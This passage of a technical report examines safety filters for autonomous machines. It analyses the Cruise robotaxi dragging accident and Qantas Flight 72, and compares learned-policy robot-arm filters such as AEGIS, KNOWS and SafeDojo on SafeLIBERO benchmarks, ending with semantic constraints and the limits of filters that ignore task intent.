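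For a side collision, the prescribed response was an "outermost lane stop". The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no reason to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software treated the car as still needing to find an acceptable place to stop. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if it had correctly identified the collision as frontal, which would have led to an emergency stop, or if its map had been correct, because it would already have met the location requirement.

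The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before it drove off again. It dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour (3.4 metres per second). A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

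The car had just tracked a pedestrian being hit by another car, lost track of her and then hit something itself. Koopman argues that after this it should have needed at least a remote assistant's approval before it moved. Exponent likewise writes that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. Koopman also objects to the industry's term for the goal of such a manoeuvre, a "minimal risk condition". The term means a stable stopped state that is meant to reduce the risk of a crash, but that state need not be the least risky one available.

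A much simpler check, which did not need to identify a person, ended the dragging. The rotation of the left rear wheel had drifted out of step with that of the other wheels, so the software classified the car as unable to move properly and stopped it. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise cars could otherwise travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over. But the check did not trigger until four seconds after the car had started to move, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Braking at half the acceleration of gravity would have stopped it in 0.7 seconds and 1.2 metres, even from its top speed during the manoeuvre.

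### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driverless software. It describes the defect as follows: the car tends to pull over when it should stay still, particularly after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in front of it. Cruise changed the collision detection subsystem and states that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the updated software. The report gives no technical details of the change.

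Cruise estimates in its fuller *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time of the accident. If such collisions happen independently at the estimated rate, the chance of at least one in that distance is about 5% to 39%. The accident is therefore consistent with the estimate, but road testing over a few million miles would often have missed the defect.

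Staying put also has a cost, since a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. Suppose that S is the expected harm of staying in the lane, D the harm of driving off with a person underneath, and p the probability that someone is there. If pulling over is otherwise harmless, the car should stay put whenever

pD > S, or p > S/D.

If dragging a person is a thousand times worse than blocking the lane, a 0.1% chance of dragging someone is enough to justify staying in the lane. The probability was surely higher than that after an impact with something that was not a vehicle, with the pedestrian missing from the tracking data. But the subsystem responded to a single diagnosis, and there is no evidence in the published analysis that it accounted for the chance that the diagnosis was wrong.

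A rule that always brakes when in doubt would also hurt people. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes a later recall of its software for unexpected braking, which can cause a close-following vehicle to hit the car. The argument for staying put is strongest when the car is already stationary, as it was here.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. An aircraft stalls, losing lift, when the angle at which the air meets the wing, called the angle of attack, becomes too large. The A330's flight control computers protected against this by pushing the nose down if the measured angle was too high. This is the right response in a real stall, and it has to work even if the pilots are pulling the nose up.

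The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, boxes that supply the computers with the angle of attack, altitude, speed and other measurements. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began to send intermittent false values, or spikes, for all of these measurements. Two minutes later, the computers reacted to spikes in the angle of attack and pitched the aircraft down.

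The unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The false angles of attack were 50.6 degrees, when the true angle was about 2 degrees. A computer gets roughly 50.6 degrees if it reads the data for an altitude of 37,000 feet as an angle. The unit did not mark the false values as invalid, so the flight control computers had to detect them.

The computers checked for this by comparing the angle from each unit with the median of the three. If one unit differed from the median by too much for more than a second, the computers ignored it for the rest of the flight. They used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2, whose sensors sit on opposite sides of the nose, to reduce the effect of air arriving from the side. If either angle differed too much from the median, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current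 average.

This worked for a single short spike, and also for a value that stayed wrong. It did not work for two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart:

1. The first spike from unit 1 triggers the hold, and the computers go on using about 2 degrees.
2. The spike ends within a second, so the computers do not reject the unit.
3. After 1.2 seconds the hold expires. If a second spike is present at that moment, it enters the average without being caught.

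The average of 2 and 50.6 degrees is about 26 degrees, well beyond the angle at which an airliner's wing stalls. The computers also limited how fast the value could change, but enough of the spike got through to trigger the protection. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. ATSB (2009) reported in an interim account that the aircraft made a second uncommanded pitch-down later in the flight.

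The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened when the aircraft first pitched down, and the ATSB found that people who were not strapped in suffered more and worse injuries.

The crew landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that the same pattern of spikes could no longer cause a pitch-down, and the maker of the reference units made them better at detecting faulty transmissions. This was the only known time the algorithm's weakness had led to a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The reference units had shown the same fault on three known occasions in over 128 million hours.

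### A wider margin or a second opinion

In both accidents the state estimate was wrong, which violated the second of the five premises behind a safety filter's guarantee. As a result, the fifth premise, that the backup is itself safe, also failed. Pulling over is safe if nobody is under the car, and pushing the nose down is safe if the angle of attack is too high.

The notation from the beginning of the report shows how the two premises are linked. A filter that works from an estimate x̂ checks whether the backup b(x̂) is safe in the state x̂. The vehicle then carries out b(x̂) in the true state x. The filter has established that

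Δ(x̂, b(x̂)) ≥ 0,

but safety depends on

Δ(x, b(x̂)) ≥ 0.

The difference is less serious for the corridor robot, because its backup is always full braking. A wrong distance makes it brake too early or too late, but doesn't make braking itself dangerous. The Cruise car also used its diagnosis to choose a manoeuvre, so a wrong diagnosis could lead it to choose a harmful one.

A wider error margin would have done little in either case. Cruise's software classified a frontal collision as a side collision, and extra clearance around the car would not have helped a pedestrian who was already underneath it. A margin on her position could have helped only if the software had used it to check whether a frontal collision was also possible. On the airliner, a protection that tolerated an error of nearly 50 degrees would never have intervened in a real stall.

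The set-based filters described for the walking robot suggest that it is better to look for a manoeuvre that is safe in every situation that fits the evidence. After the Cruise car first stopped, the evidence fitted two situations, with the person either beside the car or underneath it. Staying put would have avoided dragging her in both, while pulling over would have avoided it only if she was beside the car. With traffic approaching from behind, both choices would have carried some risk, but staying would still have been better by the inequality above.

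The airliner's computers must lower the nose if the wing is about to stall, but not if the sensor is wrong. No default is right for both situations, so the system has to determine which one it is in. It could have done so because the other two reference units still gave correct angles. The median of 2, 2 and 50.6 is 2, however large the spike and however long it lasts. With three sensors, the two correct ones can outvote a wrong one, and the same count applies to falsified rangefinders. The computers already calculated the median, but they used it to test the average and then suspended the test at the wrong moment.

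Both vehicles therefore had information that contradicted the false diagnosis, unlike the robot heating wax, which had only a colour camera and could not determine the temperature. Better use of the existing sensors could have prevented the airliner's pitch-down and, in the robotaxi's case, at least the dragging.

### Accidents without a failed part

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault in the Cruise car that could have contributed to the accident, in which the car dragged a person along the road. Nancy Leveson, who works on system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in the *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions between components can cause an accident even if no component has failed. The trade magazine *Control* reports her view that industry should stop relying on redundancy alone and treat safety as a control problem.

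In this account, which she sets out in *Engineering a Safer World*, every controller, whether a computer, a pilot or a manager, needs a model of the process it controls and chooses its actions according to that model. If this process model no longer matches the real process, the controller can give a harmful command while working exactly as designed. It may fail to act when it should, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long. The Cruise car braked too late and then pulled over when it should have stayed still. These two errors in the same accident call for different remedies.

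Flight 72 illustrates her point about redundancy. The aircraft had three reference units and three primary flight control computers. Extra computers protect against one breaking down, but all three used the same algorithm, so a fourth would have had the same weakness. A more reliable reference unit would have made the accident less likely, but it would not have removed the flaw that turned two short spikes into a dive.

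A control engineer can accept all this and still deny that it is an argument against filters. On this view, the filters were poorly designed and needed improving, since comparing sensors, testing whether their values are plausible and choosing among several backups are all part of designing a filter. The two accidents give this reply some support. A check on wheel speeds cut the dragging short, and both manufacturers responded by changing the algorithms that triggered the harmful manoeuvres.

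But the reply also gives the engineer more to prove. If the filter includes the logic that produces and checks the state estimate, a proof that assumes a correct estimate no longer covers the whole filter. The designer would also have to show that this logic selects a safe backup for every combination and timing of sensor errors within stated limits. The logic on Flight 72 would have passed both a test with one spike and a test with a permanent fault. The designer must also think of the situations to compare, and a list without "person under the car" provides no basis for keeping the car stopped. Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, is meant to help find such omissions by examining when each command could cause harm.

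*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* also includes social and organisational structures, which lie outside any filter, among the causes engineers should examine. On this account a regulator is a controller too, with its own model of how safe the cars are. On 3 October, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video of the accident in meetings with government officials. The Quinn Emanuel report found that connection problems probably disrupted playback in three of those meetings, and that Cruise did not point out the dragging. The same day, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. Cruise kept driverless cars on the road with the same collision software until California suspended its permit on 24 October. It paused the whole driverless fleet two days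 later.

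## A robot arm driven by a vision-language-action model: choosing the obstacle

Airbus's engineers knew in advance which quantity their stall protection had to monitor, but for a robot arm that follows written instructions, the obstacle changes with the task. A bottle that is in the way during one task may be the object to pick up in the next. Such arms increasingly run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Even when a VLA model interprets the instruction correctly, the arm can knock over objects in its way.

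*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a control barrier function between a vision-language-action model and the robot arm. Its filter, AEGIS, uses a second AI model to choose which obstacle the arm should avoid.

### From a sentence to a keep-out zone

AEGIS prepares its barrier in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, receives the instruction and a picture of the scene. The prompt asks it to name the single most critical obstacle by colour and type, preferably from a given list. It might answer "red milk carton".
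2. An object detector searches the picture for those words. AEGIS keeps the match with the highest confidence.
3. Two depth cameras convert the pixels of that match into points in space. AEGIS removes points outside the workspace, then the 20% of points farthest from the centre, and finally everything except the largest cluster.
4. An optimisation program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, with fixed half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres, represents the gripper.

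Let n be a direction pointing from the gripper towards the obstacle, D(n) the distance between the two centres measured along n, and s_g(n) and s_o(n) how far the gripper's and the obstacle's ellipsoids extend from their centres in that direction. The barrier is

h = D(n) − s_g(n) − s_o(n).

If the centres are 25 centimetres apart and the ellipsoids extend 12 and 5 centimetres towards each other, h is 8 centimetres. A positive h means that a plane fits between the ellipsoids, so they cannot overlap. As the arm moves, the filter adjusts n to find the direction that leaves the most room. It then solves the usual quadratic program to find, among the commands that keep h′ ≥ −10h, the one closest to the policy's. This takes about 0.36 milliseconds, roughly a 47th of the time the VLA model needs.

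The model of the arm is very simple. In the tests without rotation, the gripper's velocity is 0.2 times the command. If commands range from −1 to 1, the gripper approaches an obstacle along one axis at up to 0.2 metres per second, and the filter has no effect until the gap is below 2 centimetres. The gripper can therefore hit the obstacle at full speed if the ellipsoid is placed more than 2 centimetres too far away.

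### What the proof assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the safety assessment is accurate, the point-cloud filtering is precise and the representation of the obstacle is complete, so that both ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. The ellipsoids must also not overlap at the start. Like Kim's velocity-controlled robots, the modelled gripper is passively safe near a fixed obstacle, so the program always has a solution. The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the information the filter receives.

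The third preparation step, which removes the farthest 20% of points, can violate the premise of completeness. On a straight stick 30 centimetres long with evenly spread points, it cuts 3 centimetres off each end. On a thicker object, the fitted ellipsoid may still cover the missing parts, but the program does not check whether it does. A half-hidden object causes a similar problem, because the cameras supply no points for the hidden part.

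The proof covers only the obstacle that the vision-language model names. If the model names the milk carton and the gripper hits a wine bottle, the collision doesn't contradict the proof. The proof also doesn't cover the forearm and elbow, or the part of a held object that sticks out beyond the gripper's ellipsoid.

### 1,600 simulated episodes

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, an existing set of simulated household tasks. They took 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, and made two versions of each, one with an obstacle near the target object (Level I) and one with an obstacle in the arm's path (Level II). Each of these 32 scenarios has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. A collision does not end an episode, so the arm can hit the obstacle and still complete the task.

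The nominal controller was π0.5, a publicly released VLA model. The table gives the percentages for tests in which the gripper could both move and rotate.

| Group of tasks | Collision avoided, no filter | Collision avoided, AEGIS | Task completed, no filter | Task completed, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
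| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| All | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

When the gripper could only move without rotating, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 18.7% to 77.9% and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%.

Although the filter changes the policy's commands, it often raised the success rate, because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can block or hide the target. The effect is clearest in the task-by-task results in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026). On one Object task at Level I, AEGIS raised the policy's success rate from 0% to 74%.

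The two-stage Long tasks show the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to places that were rare in the policy's training, such as unusual heights, where the policy may behave erratically and never return to the task. The benchmark may also limit success. *DetAug* (2026), which changes the training data instead of filtering commands, found several tasks infeasible because every demonstrated way of handling the object would have hit the obstacle. In DetAug's tests, which used a different policy, AEGIS avoided most collisions but often ran out of time.

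The two overall rates, 68.9% and 67.5%, show only that the arm completed the task without hitting anything in between 36.4% and 67.5% of episodes. Agarwal (2026) independently reran AEGIS in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* and found that the arm did both in 49.75% of episodes. In the rerun, the arm had collisions in 30.75% of episodes and completed 64.88% of tasks, close to the original results.

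Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm, in two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each. They report that the unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them. They do not say how many trials they ran, so the test shows only that the system can work outside the simulator.

### Where the remaining collisions come from

AEGIS still had collisions in about 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate localisation and point-cloud filtering that makes obstacles too small. They add that the arm's unprotected links sometimes collide, but they do not count how many collisions had each cause. In the example they plot, h stays positive throughout, but a misplaced ellipsoid would go undetected, just as drifting odometry did.

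In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later built a stand-in for AEGIS that takes the obstacle from the simulator's own data, so it cannot name or locate the wrong object. Averaged over their results, the arm still had collisions in 20.8% of the static episodes. If the two filters were otherwise identical, errors in finding the obstacle would account for about a third of AEGIS's collisions, and the unguarded arm and other simplifications would account for the rest. The filters differ in other ways, so these shares are only a rough guide. They do suggest that a better vision model alone would leave many collisions, although Hu and colleagues mostly blame perception.

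Agarwal's own filter keeps AEGIS's method of finding the obstacle but guards the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each with its own constraint in the same program. It also tracks a moving obstacle by following small image patches from frame to frame. In simulations with six kinds of obstacle motion, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%. In tests on a small real arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.01).

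The filter updates the tracked obstacle's position only every quarter of a second. In that time, an obstacle moving at 5 centimetres per second travels 12.5 millimetres, and the benchmark counts a displacement of 1 millimetre as a collision. The filter also has no backup if its optimisation problem has no solution. Agarwal's software then sends the policy's original command to the arm and records the event. Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, without a guarantee.

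*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It replaces the ellipsoids with a map of occupied space and computes h by solving Poisson's equation, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface and a negative source term in the free space. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and 2 metres and h″ = −1, the solution is h = x(2 − x)/2, which is positive between the walls and largest in the middle. The filter applies the CBF inequality at many points on the arm and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of those points to cover the gaps between the points. When the gripper picks up an object, the filter adds points around it.

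Wilkinson and colleagues' filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of SafeLIBERO episodes, compared with 23.1% without it. The simulator supplied the correct obstacle labels, and the collision check differed from the original one, so the comparison with AEGIS is not exact. They state that the guarantee holds only if the perception system never underestimates the space an obstacle occupies.

### Correcting the motion while the policy generates it

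AEGIS corrects one finished command at a time and, like other CBF filters, may intervene only when the arm is already close to the obstacle. English and colleagues move the correction into the process that produces the commands. The π0.5 model generates ten commands at once by flow matching. It starts from random numbers and refines them over ten steps into a plausible motion.

After each refinement, the method adds up the ten velocities to predict the gripper's path. It then requires the clearance B to satisfy

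B_j ≥ (1 − γ)B_{j−1}

at every point j of the path. With γ = 0.9, the clearance may fall to a tenth of its previous value in one step but never below zero. If the path breaks this rule, an optimisation program finds the smallest change to all ten commands that repairs it. The corrected commands go back into the next refinement, so the policy can adapt the rest of the motion to the detour. The arm can then start to turn away several steps before the obstacle.

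The method avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes, compared with 77.85% for AEGIS, and completed 81.62% of tasks, compared with 68.13%. The gain was largest on the Long tasks, where success rose from 43.75% to 76.75%. That fits the explanation that corrections made after the fact push the policy into unfamiliar positions.

The settings differ in ways that favour the new method. It received the obstacle positions from the simulator, whereas AEGIS had to find them in images. The AEGIS figures also match Hu and colleagues' published figures for movement without rotation. Episodes with the new method averaged 484 steps on one Object task at Level II, but Hu and colleagues stopped Object episodes after 300. English and colleagues must therefore have allowed more time, which can only help a policy finish, or counted steps differently. The gain of 5 percentage points in collision avoidance could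 come entirely from the perfect obstacle positions. The larger gain in task success is better evidence for the method, but measuring it would require a test with the same inputs and time limit.

Even with exact positions, 17% of episodes had a collision. English and colleagues guard only the gripper. They also approximate its distance from the obstacle by measuring to the point on the gripper's ellipsoid that lies in the obstacle's direction. Another point may be closer, so the formula can overestimate the clearance. At Level I of the Object task with the 484-step episodes, the method avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS.

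### Reading the target from the policy's attention

AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the obstacle once, at the start, because the model is too slow to run at every step. Park and colleagues instead determine at every step which object the arm is reaching for, and treat everything else as an obstacle.

Park and colleagues read the target from the VLA model itself. The model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that assign weights to parts of the image while the model computes its next action. In four trial episodes, they looked for heads whose weights fell on the object the arm was supposed to reach, and chose the best one. Their filter, KNOWS, adds up this head's weights on each object over recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just for their size. The object with the highest score becomes the target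 if its lead is big enough. Otherwise the filter treats every object as an obstacle. A fast segmentation model tracks all the objects, and the whole filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available.

Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which obstacles move into the arm's path. The table averages their results over the four groups of tasks. The fixed filter, their stand-in for AEGIS, takes the correct obstacle from the simulator at the start and never updates it.

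| Filter | Collisions, static obstacles (Levels I and II) | Completed without collision, static | Collisions, moving obstacles (Level III) | Completed without collision, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Fixed | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

KNOWS did slightly worse than a filter with perfect information when obstacles were static. When the obstacles moved, it had about as many collisions as it did with static ones, while the fixed filter was almost useless. KNOWS protects only the gripper, and Park and colleagues do not claim a formal certificate for their barrier. If the optimization problem has no solution, the arm stops.

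The separation between policy and filter described at the start of the report is weaker here. If the policy reaches for the wrong object and the attention head follows, KNOWS classes that object as the target and stops protecting it. The filter can therefore share the policy's mistake, whereas a separate vision model might make a different one. In 80 Long episodes, Park and colleagues found that attention early in the episode was more concentrated on the correct target in successful runs than in failed ones. When one successful run and one failed run were picked at random, the concentration was higher in the successful run 89% of the time. The attention signal is therefore least reliable when the policy is about to fail, although the same measure could be used to stop the arm early.

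### A filter or a safer policy

All these filters leave the VLA model unchanged. Their developers need no examples of dangerous behaviour, and a user can attach one to a policy that someone else trained. The alternative is to train the policy to avoid obstacles.

*SafeDojo* (2026) does this inside a world model that predicts video of what the arm's actions would cause. One network judges from the predicted frames whether the task has succeeded, and another estimates the probability of contact. The training favours actions with a high value of

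task advantage − η × collision cost advantage,

where an advantage measures how much better or worse an attempt scored than others from the same starting point. The weight η rises while the average predicted cost is above a set limit and falls when it is below. The policy can thus learn from imagined collisions without breaking anything, but the prediction networks first need examples of real or simulated ones.

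*SafeDojo* compared several methods on the same base policy, OpenVLA-OFT, which had already learned from collision-free demonstrations. SafeVLA, an earlier method, trains by trial and error in a simulator, under a limit on collisions. The collision figures are averages of the per-task results.

| Method | Collision avoided, Level I | Task completed, Level I | Both, Level I | Collision avoided, Level II | Both, Level II |
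|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 43.4% |
| Base policy with AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 88.5% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 75.9% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% | 73.8% | 49.6% |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions at both levels but completed the fewest tasks. On one Long task, it avoided every collision but never finished the task. In 50 trials on real arms, 10 for each of five tasks, AEGIS completed 8 without touching the obstacle, and SafeDojo completed 35.

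These results contradict the rise in task success that Hu and colleagues found with π0.5. The base policy may explain part of the difference. OpenVLA-OFT had already learned to avoid many obstacles, so the filter had fewer accidents to prevent, and OpenVLA-OFT may recover less well than π0.5 from an unfamiliar position. *SafeDojo* also tested AEGIS as a competitor to its own method, and another team might have tuned AEGIS better.

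Training has drawbacks that the table does not show. SafeDojo used 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. It trained a separate version of the policy for each task, using 32 large graphics processors. All the policies were trained only on Level I, and SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA almost disappeared on Level II, where the obstacles were in different places. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), another benchmark, found that more varied training data made policies safer but did not bring them to strict compliance. A trained policy also has no separate check to stop a bad command while the arm is running.

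Agarwal suggests combining the approaches, since a filter works with any policy, including one trained for safety. *SafeDojo* tested a simple version of this by running the AEGIS filter on a policy trained with collision-free demonstrations. The combination avoided more collisions than the policy alone, but the share of Level I tasks completed without a collision fell from 39% to 28.5%. Hu and colleagues recommend training the policy on the positions the filter pushes it into, which might recover some of that loss.

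## A cup of water above a laptop: harm without collision and tasks that are wrong

AEGIS and the related filters for vision-language-action models guard against one kind of harm, contact with an obstacle. An arm that carries a full cup of water over an open laptop hits nothing, but one jolt can spill the water and ruin the laptop. The space above the laptop is empty, so a filter that only measures distances to solid objects lets the cup pass. The danger depends on what the arm is carrying, since a dry sponge could take the same route safely.

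In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (October 2024), Brunke, Zhang and colleagues proposed a filter that treats the cup and the sponge differently. Its rules, which they call semantic constraints, depend on what the objects are as well as where they are. To their knowledge, they were the first to combine semantic understanding with formal safety guarantees for robot control.

### Three rules for one cup

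Before the arm moves, the software builds a labelled map of the scene from 50 to 200 images taken with a depth camera. It divides each image into objects, merges the views into one point cloud per object, and labels each cloud with the best-fitting category from a standard list.

The software then prompts a language model, GPT-4o, with the names of the object in the gripper and one object in the scene. The model classifies a given spatial relation between them as safe or unsafe, using a set of twelve relations such as "above", "under" and "around". It also outputs whether the arm should be cautious near the scene object and whether the arm may rotate what it is holding. The software repeats each spatial query several times and takes the majority answer. For a cup of water and a laptop, the resulting rules are that the arm must not hold the cup above the laptop, must be careful near the laptop,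 and must keep the cup upright.

Each rule changes a different part of the CBF program. For "not above", the software copies the laptop's points, shifts the copy to a height beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape called a superquadric around both. With x, y and z measured from the centre of the shape and a, b and c as its half-widths, the barrier is

h = (|x/a|^(2/ε₂) + |y/b|^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/c|^(2/ε₁) − 1.

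If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 1, the shape is an ellipsoid, and smaller values make it more like a box. Suppose both are 0.5 and a is 0.2 metres. At a point level with the centre and 0.3 metres to the side, h is 1.5⁴ − 1, or about 4.1. h falls to zero at 0.2 metres and is negative over the laptop. The region extends higher than the arm can reach, so the cup has to go round the laptop.

"Be careful" changes the class-K function α, which limits how fast h may fall, and leaves the region unchanged. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues replaced α(h) = h² with α(h) = h²/4. If the arm always approaches as fast as the filter allows, h takes 9 seconds to fall from 1 to 0.1 with h² and 36 seconds with h²/4.

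"Keep upright" adds a penalty to the quantity that the program minimises. The penalty grows as the gripper turns further from the orientation in which it picked up the cup, and as it turns faster. Brunke and colleagues chose a penalty because a strict limit would make the program infeasible more often. As a result, the filter may tilt the cup to satisfy the other rules, and the proof of forward invariance covers the cup's position but not whether the water spills.

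### How often the rules were right

In the main experiment, people steered a real arm by remote control through three scenes, with five runs for each combination of scene and held object. The table gives the average percentage of time the arm broke at least one rule. The geometric filter prevents collisions but has no semantic rules.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
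|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Nothing | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

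Violations were counted against the same list of rules that the filter enforced, so the zeros in the last column show that it enforced the list, not that the list was right. The arm also took velocity commands in scenes where nothing else moved, so it resembled the passively safe robots that Kim criticised as too easy a test.

The rotation penalty worked fairly well. The gripper's median rotation speed was 75% lower with the cup of water than with the dry sponge. In a small user study on moving a bottle, people completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it. They never broke a rule with the filter, but broke one 5% of the time without it.

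To check the language model's list, Brunke and colleagues compared its answers with more than 50 correct constraints they had written for various objects and scenes. When asked for all the constraints at once, the model found 78% of the correct ones, but only 29% of those it gave were correct. When asked about each constraint separately, it found 99%, and 60% of those it gave were correct. If there were exactly 50 correct constraints, the model would have given about 83 constraints, including 33 needless ones.

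A missing rule leaves the laptop unprotected, and the filter's calculations don't reveal the omission. A needless rule closes off a column of space up to the limit of the arm's reach, and a few such columns on a crowded table could leave the arm without a clear path. The figures probably overstate accuracy somewhat, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the wording of the questions until the answers were accurate enough on their validation data.

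### A constraint given as a picture or a sentence

Brunke and colleagues' filter needs a rule that engineers can turn into a shape. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user show the robot an image of the outcome to avoid. It extends the latent safety filters used for the wax and the bag of sweets. In those filters, the failure set is fixed during training.

A small network compares the latent state of the present scene with that of the user's image and outputs a similarity between −1 and 1. The safety margin is the negative of this similarity, so it falls as the scene grows more similar to the image. Conformal calibration on pairs of images with known similarity sets the threshold for failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so one filter learns to avoid many outcomes.

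In a simulation, the filter had to keep a car away from places shown in 50 images. It classified states as safe or unsafe with 94.2% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, compared with 96.5% for a filter trained on one fixed place. Without the small comparison network, accuracy fell to 75.5%. A user can also adjust the clearance by changing the calibration data. When the data defined failure as coming within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively.

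In a test with a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, the image showed chocolates lying where they were not supposed to go. Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards such places, and the chocolates came too close in less than 2% of the recorded states. When they chose a place between two regions that each had a separately trained fixed filter, only the new filter recognised it as unsafe.

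A picture of a bad state doesn't show what is bad about it. The chocolates might be in the wrong place, too close together or too near the brush. The designers of this experiment settled the question beforehand by training the comparison network on object positions. The filter can therefore accept new positions as constraints, but it has no basis for accepting a new kind of harm. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claims to images like those in the world model's training data.

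A user can name the relevant feature in words. In August 2026, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested a filter that takes camera images and sentences such as "avoid the milk box". Each result comes from 50 simulated scenes. When the arm had to move a block, the filter cut the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. When the arm had to wipe a table, the collision rate fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%.

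Poor vision was only one cause, since a version that received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator still had collisions in 46% of the block scenes. But the filter did respond to the sentence. When the nominal controller steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the sentence named that object as an obstacle and in 74% if it did not. For objects that were absent from the filter's training, the gap was much smaller, with figures of 52% and 60%.

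The filter did better when the sentence named the block to pick up next. The nominal controller always reached for the wrong block, but with the filter the arm picked up only the right blocks in 80% of the three-block scenes. When the researchers then named a cube of a certain colour and the scene contained only a cylinder of that colour, the filter usually guided the arm to the cylinder. Whether this was right depends on what the user meant, which can't be determined from the sentence or the image.

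### A safe route to a harmful goal

The constraints so far concern how the robot does its task, but the task itself can also be wrong. Suppose someone asks a robot arm to hand a glass of cleaning fluid to a person who expects a drink. Many cleaning fluids are mostly water, so the glass weighs about the same as a glass of water, and the arm grips, lifts and carries it in the same way.

An ordinary safety filter receives a state x and a proposed command u, and sends φ(x, u) to the motors. The state contains the arm's joint angles and the positions of the glass, the obstacles and the person. The state and u are the same in both kitchens, so the filter's output must be the same too. If it allows the arm to serve the water, it also allows the arm to serve the cleaning fluid.

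This resembles the wax that looked the same at two temperatures, but a better sensor might not help here. The instruction already names the fluid, and a camera may be able to read the label on its bottle. The vision-language-action model that proposes the motion receives both the instruction and the camera image. The filter does not use this information because it was designed to check motions regardless of their purpose.

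The filter does well by its own measure in the second kitchen. The glass hits nothing, h never becomes negative, and if the filter has a rule for keeping cups upright, no water spills. In most tests with the π0.5 model, AEGIS raised the share of tasks that the arm completed, and there is no reason this benefit should be limited to harmless tasks. The filter's calculation does not include the robot's task intent, meaning what the robot is trying to bring about.

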